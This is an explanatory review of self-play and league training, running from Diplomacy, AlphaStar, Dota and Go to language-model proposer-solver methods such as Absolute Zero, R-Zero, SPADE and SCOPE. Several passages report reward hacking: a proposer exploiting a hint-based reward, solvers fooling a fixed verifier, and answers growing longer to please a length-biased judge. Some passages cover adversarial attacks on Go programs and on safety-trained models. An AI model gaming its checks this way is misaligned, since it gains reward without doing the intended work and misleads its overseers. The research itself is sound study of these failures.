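In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe, and all write their orders before anyone reveals them. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attacker's order exactly. At most one player can win outright, but winning without help is almost impossible. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players cannot exchange messages and must signal their intentions through their moves.

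In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. They began with a two-player variant, France against Austria, where the zero-sum guarantee applies. DORA scored 78 per cent against top human players, after a statistical correction for luck. The researchers then froze DORA and trained an opponent to beat it, which won 90.5 per cent of the games, so DORA was still far from equilibrium even though it was superhuman. This did not surprise the researchers, because exploiting a fixed player is much easier than becoming hard to exploit. The guarantee describes where training would end with unlimited resources, and a real run can stop far short of that.

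In the full game, one agent played against six copies of another. Seven equally good players would each score about 14.3 per cent. SearchBot is an earlier agent that learned from human games. The "human-start agent" began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
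| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

No single ranking fits these results. Copies of DORA easily beat any outsider, including a DORA trained with a different random seed, but DORA does poorly when it is the outsider. This is probably because each training run settles on its own conventions. For example, two players who want to attack a third must agree on who attacks and who supports, and either arrangement works if both expect it. Unlike in cycling, training converges, but to one of many incompatible equilibria, and more self-play would not bring it closer to the one people use.

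Bakhtin and colleagues' 2022 agent, Diplodocus, deals with this by penalising departures from human play. In self-play it maximises u − λD, where u is the expected score, D measures how far its move probabilities are from those of a network that imitates people, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A larger λ makes it imitate people more closely. During training, Diplodocus draws λ at random for each player, to represent people who follow convention to different degrees. In actual games it uses a small λ for its own moves, so it mostly pursues its score.

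Diplodocus and DORA played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with one agent against six humans in each game. Among the 43 participants who played at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by rating, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans, but its two versions had average scores of 26 and 27 per cent, about twice DORA's 13 per cent.

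The imitation network stayed fixed throughout training, so Diplodocus needed old human games but no new ones. Self-play for other tasks that involve people may likewise need a fixed model of human behaviour. If that model can be built from existing data, this requirement is compatible with the forecast that models will improve without new human data.

### Which language-model tasks are contests

Little of this applies to a model that solves problems with checked answers. A proof's validity does not depend on who else has submitted one. If two solvers take the same test, the gap between their scores is a difference between two ratings, with no cyclic part. A solver may still lose an old skill while gaining a new one, but a fixed test will show the loss. Cycling can enter through the proposer, whose reward depends on the solver's current weaknesses, and *R-Diverse* describes proposers that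 return to earlier kinds of question. But solvers do not beat one another in a cycle, as the moves in rock-paper-scissors do, so cycles of strategy are unlikely to be the main cause of plateaus in mathematics and programming.

In debate, negotiation, and attack and defence, an argument or offer can work against one opponent and fail against another. The three games in *SPIRAL* show how much such contests differ. Tic-tac-toe has the spinning-top shape. Kuhn poker, played with three cards, looked more like Blotto when Czarnecki and colleagues analysed it. Negotiation falls outside the guarantee whenever both sides can gain from a deal, though *SPIRAL*'s win-or-lose scoring made its version zero-sum. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes MARSHAL, which trains language models by self-play in both cooperative and competitive games and improved their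 results on multi-agent tests. Self-play can evidently help in games outside the guarantee, at least for a while.

In attack-and-defence training, a model that faces a fixed opponent learns too narrow a defence. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) found that a model trained to refuse a fixed set of harmful prompts overfitted to them, while a model trained against an attacker that kept learning was better at handling attacks it had not seen in training.

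Programs that fight each other show the same narrowness more clearly. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Programs that evolved against one opponent became specialists. Together they beat or drew with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but any one of them beat only about 28 per cent. The researchers then required each new program to fight all the earlier ones, much as each player in fictitious play responds to all of the opponent's past moves. Over many rounds, the programs became better all-rounders against human-written opponents that had played no part in their evolution. But as the list of earlier programs grows, each new program changes the set of opponents less, so there is less pressure to find something new.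 The language model itself did not learn during the experiment, so the results are evidence about the contest, not about whether a model's own skills would keep growing.

### Cycles in the judgements of language models

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask a language model to choose the better of two. The judge's preferences then determine which answer wins, and they can be cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) even if the answers differ in quality. A judge that chose by coin flip would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of sets of three answers, because two of the eight possible outcomes of the three comparisons are cyclic.

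In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's preferences form a cycle, using a standard set of instructions and answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4 to 8 per cent of the instructions. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21 to 23 per cent, close to what coin-flipping would give. For over 96 per cent of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one preference when the two answers swapped places in the prompt. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 for Llama-4 and 15.3 for Gemini-2.5. These judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be more consistent.

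A low average rate of cyclic judgments can hide high rates on particular inputs. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, asked four models to compare eight summaries of each of 30 articles. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 per cent of triples were cyclic on average, but one judge reached 30.4 per cent on one article. Across all the criteria, between a third and two thirds of the articles had at least one cycle. Eight summaries form 56 triples, and one cyclic triple is enough for an article to count, so this share can be high even when cycles are rare.

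If such cycles are a stable feature of the judge, a self-play training run could keep following them, whereas noise would average out over many comparisons. Gupta and Kumar lean towards noise, because removing the cycles from the rankings did not reliably bring them closer to human ones. Xu and colleagues found that some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles remained even where the order of the answers did not affect its preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers an explanation from voting theory, in which a model mixes several consistent orderings. Suppose a judge ranks three answers A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity, and prefers whichever answer wins on two of the three counts. It will always prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

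Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, produced the most cycles when the three models were of similar quality. As the three-player example above shows, a small cyclic part can overturn a small difference in rating. Successive versions in a self-play run are also similar in quality. But when Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycle among any three of their 20 models. A milder inconsistency remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 per cent of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68 per cent of the time. Such discrepancies changed rankings based on a single opponent, and only a fifth of the models kept the same rank whichever opponent was used. A self-play run that compares its versions on many prompts would therefore probably not go in circles at first. It is less certain that this would last,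 because none of the 20 models had been trained on this judge's preferences, and such training could push a model towards answers on which those preferences are cyclic.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend a simple check called the coefficient of consistency, which summarises the size of the cyclic part in one figure. It equals 1 − T/Tₘₐₓ, where T is the number of cyclic triples and Tₘₐₓ is the largest number possible. But a judge with a high coefficient can still be untrustworthy. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer produces no cyclic triples, so it scores a perfect 1. A model trained by self-play against that judge would not go in circles, but its rating would climb steadily as its answers grew longer without getting better.

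## League training and what it did and did not fix

The usual remedy for cycling builds on fictitious play. The training program saves copies of the learner as it improves, and the learner plays against these as well as against itself. The program also has to choose which old copies the learner plays most often. In the fullest version, it trains extra agents only to find the learner's weaknesses. Researchers call this population of opponents a league.

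### A growing table of results

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, set out a general recipe called policy-space response oracles. A policy is a complete strategy, such as a trained network, and an oracle is any method of finding a strong reply to given opponents. The recipe runs as follows:

1. Begin with one policy, for example one that moves at random.
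2. Play the policies in the population against one another and enter the average results in a table.
3. From the table, calculate a mixture, which gives each policy a probability.
4. Train a new policy against opponents picked at random according to the mixture.
5. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 2.

If the first policy in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, the best reply is paper. With only rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium mixture is all paper, so the next best reply is scissors. Once all three are in the table, the equilibrium gives each a probability of one third, and the process stops because no reply can beat that mixture on average. Plain self-play finds the same moves in the same order, but it discards each one when it finds the next, so it returns to rock after scissors.

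The mixture may give a large share to a weak policy. In the earlier example of players A, B and C with a cyclic advantage of 3, the equilibrium gives A and C four ninths each and B one ninth. A has the lowest rating, but it beats C, so a new policy must still play well against A.

Several older methods are special cases of this recipe. If the newest policy gets all the weight, the learner trains only against its latest version. Equal weights give fictitious play. Using the table's equilibrium gives a method called double oracle, which always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player game if every reply is exactly the best one. A trained network is only roughly the best reply. In the worst case, every possible strategy also has to join the population first, as happened in rock-paper-scissors, and that is impossible in Go. Lanctot and colleagues also saw a risk that policies trained only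 against an equilibrium would handle other opponents badly, so they gave every policy in the population at least a small probability.

### Rewarding useful variety

A new policy adds little if it behaves like an old one or differs only in how it loses. Balduzzi and colleagues measured useful variety as the sum of pᵢpⱼ·max(rᵢⱼ, 0) over all pairs of policies, where pᵢ is the weight of policy i in the equilibrium and rᵢⱼ is its result against policy j. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, three of the nine pairings are wins and each has a weight of one ninth, so the variety is one third. If one policy beats all the others, it has all the weight in the equilibrium and the variety is zero.

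Their variant of the recipe increases this quantity. It trains each policy in the equilibrium only against those it already beats or draws with, so that the policy builds on its strengths. Training against the policies that beat it would make the population less varied, even though that sounds more sensible. In rock-paper-scissors, rock would learn to beat paper by becoming more like scissors, paper would learn to beat scissors by becoming more like rock, and all three would grow more alike.

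The variant was the strongest of the three population methods compared with self-play on Colonel Blotto. It also came first in a game where players place servers to attract customers. Self-play came last in that game, even when the researchers kept all its earlier players. Both results held over a wide range of training budgets, but those budgets covered only the training of new policies. They left out the games needed to fill in the table, whose size grows with the square of the population. The method can also fail by producing more and more specialists, each with a trick that works against a single opponent.

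### AlphaStar

The best-known league trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. In StarCraft, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. About 10²⁶ actions are possible at each step, and unit types counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents.

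Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the solution in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained networks to imitate 971,000 human games. Starting from those networks, they trained a league of 12 agents for StarCraft's three "races", or sides.

| Agents | Opponents | Return to the imitation network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main agents | 35% current main agents; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Never |
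| 3 main exploiters | Current main agents, or past ones if they rarely win | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after a time limit |
| 6 league exploiters | All past players | 25% chance whenever they add a copy to the league |

Main agents have to beat every other agent in the league. A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents, so it can specialise in a single weakness, which the main agents then have to fix. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the league can counter. Resetting exploiters to the imitation network encourages them to find different weaknesses the next time.

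Playing all past opponents equally often would waste many games on players the agent already beats every time. The main rule therefore weights each opponent by (1 − x)ᵖ, where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent and p sets how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. If an agent beats three past players in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games, setting p = 2 gives them about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of its training games. A second rule, x(1 − x), favours evenly matched opponents and would give them 18, 50 and 32 per cent. Main exploiters use the second rule against past main agents when the current ones are too strong to learn from.

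Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days, or about 17,000 processor-days for all 12, and the league grew to almost 900 players. The three main agents, one for each race, then played anonymously on the game's official server. Their ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 put them all in Grandmaster, the top division, and above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. They were not superhuman, since the same method of calculation gave the professional Dario Wünsch, who advised the project, a rating of 6,334.

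The main agents also largely avoided cycles. Among players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Exploiters outnumbered main agents in the league, which may explain part of the difference. But recent players also dominated the equilibrium of the whole league, as expected if new strategies are better than old ones and not just different.

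### What the league added to human data

The team trained reduced versions of the system on one map and with one race to see which parts mattered. In the ratings below, a bot that does nothing scores 0 and the game's "very easy" bot scores 418.

| Version | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Main agents without human data | 149 |
| Imitation of human games only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
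| ... with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| ... and rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |
| ... and main exploiters | 1,693 |
| ... and league exploiters | 1,824 |

Human data accounts for a gain of 1,391 points in AlphaStar, and the exploiters for another 284. Without human data, training did not reach the level of the "very easy" bot. When the agent started from human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points until the researchers also kept it close to human strategies. Like Diplodocus in Diplomacy, AlphaStar needed a fixed set of human games but no new ones.

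These runs were short, and the table does not include a full league trained without human data. DeepMind thought such a league would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies, because an agent must take thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won.

In a further comparison without exploiters, adding past opponents to self-play did much more to prevent forgetting than to increase average strength. Plain self-play reached 1,519 points, almost as many as the 1,540 reached by mixing self-play with weighted past opponents. Fictitious self-play, which chose past opponents uniformly, reached only 1,143. Against the past version that each agent did worst against, plain self-play had an average win rate of 46 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the other methods.

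### OpenAI Five did without exploiters

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a simpler mixture. Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five, and the program, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team. It played 80 per cent of its training games against its current self and 20 per cent against past versions. Each past version had a score that fell whenever the current agent beat it, so versions that could still win were chosen as opponents more often.

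OpenAI Five learned without human games, although its developers designed a detailed reward and scripted some decisions, such as which items to buy. They created variety by randomising the characters, items and starting conditions. In April 2019, it beat the world champions 2–0. It then played 7,257 public games over four days and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4 per cent. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, the win rate was 99.0 per cent.

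Training against a mixture of current and past selves was enough to beat the best human team at Dota, at least with 17 of the game's 117 characters. This does not prove that exploiters are unnecessary, because Dota and StarCraft are different games and the programs differed in many other ways. People could look for weaknesses during four days of public games, and 29 teams won, but this is a weaker test than an adversary that trains on millions of games.

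The project also shows that a run's history can make it plateau below the skill its method can reach. Over ten months, the developers changed the game version, the network and the training settings more than twenty times without restarting training. They then trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings, using about a fifth of the compute. It beat the original, which had levelled off, in over 98 per cent of games and was still improving when they stopped it.

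### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Exploitability is how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it. Nobody can calculate it exactly for a game as large as Go, so researchers estimate it, as they did for DORA, by measuring how often a newly trained adversary beats a frozen copy of the agent. This estimate is a lower bound, since a better adversary might win more often.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule about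 when to pass stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program.

The new adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It still lost 97 per cent of games when given enough search to make it far stronger than any human. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a leading KataGo bot online.

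The adversary beat KataGo but was a poor Go player and lost to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues note that this cycle is hard to reconcile with the view that cycles become rare as skill rises. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents but left it exploitable, because games between copies of KataGo rarely trained it to handle rings of stones.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it won again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried two defences of their own. One replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which was also vulnerable. The other ran for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against the latest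 attacker, and then a new attacker trained against the improved defender.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | Ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring attack, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
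| December 2023, more such training | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, more such training | Ring attack, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. The rows differ in search settings and in how long the adversary trained, so small differences between their results mean little.

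The nine rounds are the closest thing in Go to AlphaStar's main exploiters. Later defenders usually beat all the earlier attackers, and later attackers beat the earlier defenders, so the rounds did not cycle. Even so, the newly trained attacker in the last row used less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute. Training can therefore avoid cycles and still leave weaknesses that an attacker can exploit with little compute.

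A full league might do better. The nine attackers descended from one another and all used some form of ring, whereas AlphaStar's exploiters regularly started afresh. Wang and colleagues suggest that population methods may be more robust than self-play, though they need more compute, but neither Go study tried one. AlphaStar's rating doesn't show whether a league solves the problem, because its opponents did not know they were playing it and could not practise against it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost to an early version, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

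How much exploitability matters to the forecast depends on the task. A weakness that appears only under attack does not necessarily limit a model that proves theorems, but it matters in computer security and in refusing harmful requests. It also matters whenever a model acts as the verifier. A solver trained to win the approval of a fixed verifier is much like an adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it may find wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

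### The cost, and the missing tasks

Much of a league's compute goes to agents that nobody intends to use, such as the exploiters that made up nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents. Comparing every pair among 900 players takes about 400,000 match-ups. The full table of results for K policies and n players has Kⁿ entries, so 100 policies need 10,000 entries in a two-player game and a million in a three-player game. Lanctot and colleagues developed a version that estimates the mixture during training without storing the table, but it is somewhat less accurate.

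The variety a league produces is also confined to one game, and more compute does not change that. A league can supply opponents that use new strategies, but AlphaStar's league could only produce better StarCraft players. Of the forecast's four premises, league training helps with supply, and only while players still have more to learn from the game. It does not by itself make skills transfer. To keep improving at general reasoning, a model would also need new kinds of problems.

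### Leagues with language models

In the clearest tests so far, language models write the programs that play but do not learn. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the table, mixture and reply steps but had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new policy as a program. The prompt contained the opponents' code or a description of how they played. In some versions, the model also revised its program after seeing the results.

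The method was tested on 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. After 20 iterations, the resulting mixtures of programs played 43 hand-written programs, most of which had an exploitable pattern. The table gives each mixture's average score per match and its loss to the opponent that beat it by the most.

| Method | Average score | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per program, no information about opponents | 135 | 614 |
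| One attempt, with descriptions of opponents | 130 | 67 |
| Repeated revision, with opponents' code | 160 | 38 |
| Evolutionary search over programs | 51 | 25 |
| Same recipe with neural networks as policies | −109 | 423 |
| A language model choosing every move itself | 193 | 67 |

Information about the opponents barely changed the average score of programs written in one attempt, but it cut the worst loss by about 90%. This resembles the AlphaStar comparison, in which past opponents mainly protected against bad match-ups. The measured worst loss is again only a lower bound, because a new program written to beat the mixture might win by more. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data likely includes rock-paper-scissors strategies, which probably explains part of the large lead over neural networks.

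*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) also has language models write competing programs, and one version keeps an archive of good programs that differ from one another. The paper tested the approach in a game of tag between simulated cars and in a contest over a password that a chatbot had to protect. As in the Core War experiment, the programs improved while the language model stayed the same.

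Attack-and-defence training changes the model. In the safety experiment described earlier, the attacker that kept learning had much the same role as a main exploiter. Given the Go results, a stricter test would be to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it.

None of these experiments shows that a league improves general reasoning. They measure success in the game or resistance to attack. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) also measures success in the game, and reports that self-play raised a language model's average win rate against four opponents by about 30 per cent over the baselines. The gains on reasoning tests come from self-play without a league. Liu and colleagues found that training against a fixed opponent failed, while models trained by self-play kept improving. This suggests that a changing opponent is useful,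 but not that a population of opponents is better than one. *MARSHAL* (2025) also reports transfer from two-player games to reasoning tasks, and leaves the diversity of larger populations to future work.

A direct test would train the same model with and without a league, using equal compute, and compare them on problems outside the game. The difference may be small in mathematics and programming, where solvers do not beat one another in cycles. Any benefit there would have to come from the variety of problems the league's members set.

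## How language models train on problems they set themselves

Most self-play systems for mathematics and programming use a proposer and a solver. These systems differ mainly in how they reward the proposer and decide whether an answer is right.

### One round, step by step

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to write short Python programs and answer questions about them. A round works like this:

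1. Write a problem. The prompt shows the model six of its own earlier problems and asks for a different one. The model writes a program and an input. Suppose the program removes the even numbers from a list and reverses the rest, and the input is 3, 4, 7, 10, 5.
2. Test the problem. Python runs the program twice. The system rejects any program that fails, uses a forbidden module or gives two different results. Otherwise the output, here 5, 7, 3, becomes the correct answer.
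3. Attempt it. The same model, now with the solver's prompt, sees the program and the input and predicts the output. Suppose two of its eight attempts are right.
4. Reward both roles. A right answer earns the solver 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1. The proposer's reward depends on the success rate, here 2/8.
5. Update the model. Outputs that earned more than the average for their role and type of problem become more likely, and the others become less likely.

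In another type of problem, the solver sees a program and its output and has to find an input that produces that output. In a further type, it sees a description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and has to write a program that also handles the hidden half. The whole process began from one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

Many systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which calculates the update from a group of attempts at the same problem. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five attempts earn 1 and the others 0, the successful ones score about +1.2 and the failures about −0.8. If all five succeed or all five fail, every score is zero and the solver learns nothing from the problem. The proposer therefore has to find problems that the solver solves only some of the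 time.

Other systems train the proposer and the solver as separate copies of the starting model. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, compared this with training one shared model for both roles. With separate copies, the solver's average score on mathematics tests peaked at 49.1 after three rounds. The shared model's average peaked at 47.3 after the first round, and its majority answers were correct less often. They suspect that a model setting its own questions becomes overconfident in its answers.

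### Rewarding a good problem

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both reward the proposer based on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. Absolute Zero's reward is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise. R-Zero's is 1 − 2|s − ½|, which peaks when half the attempts succeed.

| Success rate s | Absolute Zero: 1 − s, or 0 at the extremes | R-Zero: 1 − 2\|s − ½\| |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
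| 1/2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give no reward for problems that are trivial or apparently impossible, but they treat hard ones differently. Absolute Zero gives its highest reward for a problem that the solver gets right once in eight attempts. R-Zero gives four times as much reward for a problem the solver gets right half the time as for a one-in-eight problem. Huang and colleagues justify this with the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, which is s(1 − s) for a success rate s. Earlier theoretical work shows that the gap between the current solver and the best possible one has a lower bound proportional to this variance, which is 0.25 at s = ½ but only 0.11 at s = 1/8.

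Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate s for hard problems. A solver that succeeds one time in 20 will fail all eight attempts about 66 per cent of the time, and Absolute Zero then gives no reward for a problem that might have been useful.

R-Zero has no answer key, so it defines s differently, as the share of attempts that agree with the most common answer. This means s can never be exactly 0. If ten attempts give one answer four times, a second four times and a third twice, then s is 0.4 and the reward is 0.8. A badly worded question can split the solver's answers in this way and get as high a reward as a hard one.

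R-Zero also subtracts a penalty for repetition. If a quarter of the questions in a batch resemble one another, each of them loses 0.25. Removing this penalty lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8.

### Checks from outside the model

A grounded reward comes from a check outside the model, such as running code. Absolute Zero is the clearest example. Zhao and colleagues trained models for 500 steps and tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B, an open Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 39.8 to 46.8, and that of a coding variant rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Gains among the coding models increased with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

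The rules of a game are equally reliable. In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues needed no separate proposer because the opponent's moves create the problems, and their model gained 10.5 points on reasoning benchmarks. However, the rules only determine who won, so a model can win with bad reasoning if its opponent plays worse.

Documents can provide both problems and answers. In *SPICE* (2025), a proposer writes questions from a large collection of web documents, and a solver answers them without seeing the source. Unlike in ordinary self-play, access to the documents gives the proposer information that the solver lacks. It also helps prevent the model from training on facts it has made up. *SPICE* outperformed self-play without documents on both mathematical and general reasoning benchmarks. The method still depends on text written by people, although they don't have to write the problems.

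*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) went further and had a model write whole training environments. Each environment is a program that sets up a situation, responds to the solver's actions and decides the reward. In a simple word game, for example, the program would choose a word, give feedback on each guess and stop after six tries. The proposer draws on documents and a memory of earlier environments. The paper cites reports that major AI laboratories are considering spending over $1 billion a year on training environments.

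*SPADE* has its solver try each environment with and without a hint, and rewards the proposer with the difference between the two average scores. If the solver averages 0.8 with the hint and 0.3 without it, the proposer earns 0.5. An environment that is impossible or trivial both with and without the hint earns nothing. The proposer could exploit this reward with a hint that reveals an unguessable password, which would create a large difference without teaching the solver much. The training recipe includes safeguards against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers intended.

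The largest *SPADE* model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 5.3 points higher than the strongest model trained on fixed environments on eight benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. *SPADE*'s lead grew with model size. One of the fixed-environment models used RLVE, a collection of hand-written environments with adjustable difficulty. In separate training for tool use, the 30-billion-parameter *SPADE* model gained 13.9 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another.

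### Checks by a model

Many questions have answers that no program or set of rules can check. For these, R-Zero relies on a majority vote, which is an intrinsic reward because it depends only on the model's agreement with itself. In each of three rounds, the trained proposer writes 8,000 mathematics questions and the solver attempts each one ten times. The solver is then trained only on the questions for which three to seven attempts match the most common answer.

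Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1, and the 8-billion-parameter version's rose from 48.6 to 53.6. Two models derived from Meta's Llama improved less, by 2.7 and 2.1 points. A fourth round of training made the 4-billion-parameter model worse.

For writing and advice, even a majority vote does not work, because good answers differ. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a separately trained reward model to score the answers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. At first, the proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, so it was highest for impossible requests. After 1,000 steps, the proposer was generating requests for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres on a single scuba tank. With a different reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code.

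Kuba and colleagues then gave both roles an extra reward for quality, scored by a frozen copy of the starting model. They write that training could now continue "effectively, indefinitely". This means training remained stable, not that the model kept improving. The trained model won 40.6 per cent of comparisons with its starting version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions. The starting model would win a third of comparisons with itself, because the scoring treats wins, ties and losses as equally likely when the two models are identical.

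Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, dispensed with a judge during training. The proposer writes a question and a hint, and the solver answers the question without the hint. The system then calculates how much less likely that answer becomes once the solver sees the hint. Averaged over the T word fragments in the answer, the reward is

δ = (1/T) Σ [log p(fragment without hint) − log p(fragment with hint)].

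If the hint halves the probability of every fragment, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. The solver then writes a second answer with the hint, and training makes the solver prefer that answer to the first. Nothing checks that the second answer is better, and a misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one. The paper's mathematical guarantee holds only if few of these preferences are wrong. *G-Zero* reports gains of up to 3.7 points on AlpacaEval and 5.2 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a 5.2-point gain is fewer than two extra correct answers.

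Documents can make a model's judgement more reliable. In *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026), the proposer writes open-ended tasks from Wikipedia articles. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the same article, writes a marking scheme and grades the solver, which has to find the information by searching. The proposer's reward is the same as R-Zero's, with the average mark in place of s. After three rounds, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had gained 5.4 to 10.4 points on eight benchmarks of research, planning, advice and writing.

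Using a model as the judge required several safeguards. Without a relevance check, the proposer increasingly proposed generic tasks unrelated to the article. The solver also wrote longer and longer answers when there was no length penalty, because the judge tended to give longer ones higher marks.

Chen, Wang and Qu observe in their survey that self-improvement tends to be stronger when the check is stronger. They rank formal verifiers as the strongest check and a model's judgment of its own work as the weakest. The gains reported here don't follow that order, since *SCOPE*'s largest gain exceeds R-Zero's. But the two systems were evaluated on different tests, and a language model graded *SCOPE*'s answers. The advantage of a stronger check may also appear mainly in longer runs, when the solver has had more time to learn the judge's weaknesses.

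### Compared with human-written problems

Several papers also report results for the same starting model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning on problems or prompts from existing datasets. The last column of the table below shows these results.

| System and starting model | Before | After self-play | After training on existing problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
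| Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Absolute Zero, Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 49.0 |
| R-Zero, Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.6 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Language Self-Play, Llama-3.2-3B | 33.3 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| SCOPE, OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

In eight of the nine cases, the two methods score within 2 points of each other. The exception is the coding model in Absolute Zero. It was compared with a model trained only on coding problems, although mathematics makes up half the score. On coding alone, self-play led by only 1.6 points, 61.6 to 60.0.

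Zhao and colleagues report that their best self-play model beat every earlier model of its size by at least 1.8 points. But it started from the coding variant of the base model, while its closest rival started from the general variant. When self-play also started from the general variant, it scored 1.8 points lower than training on 57,000 existing problems.

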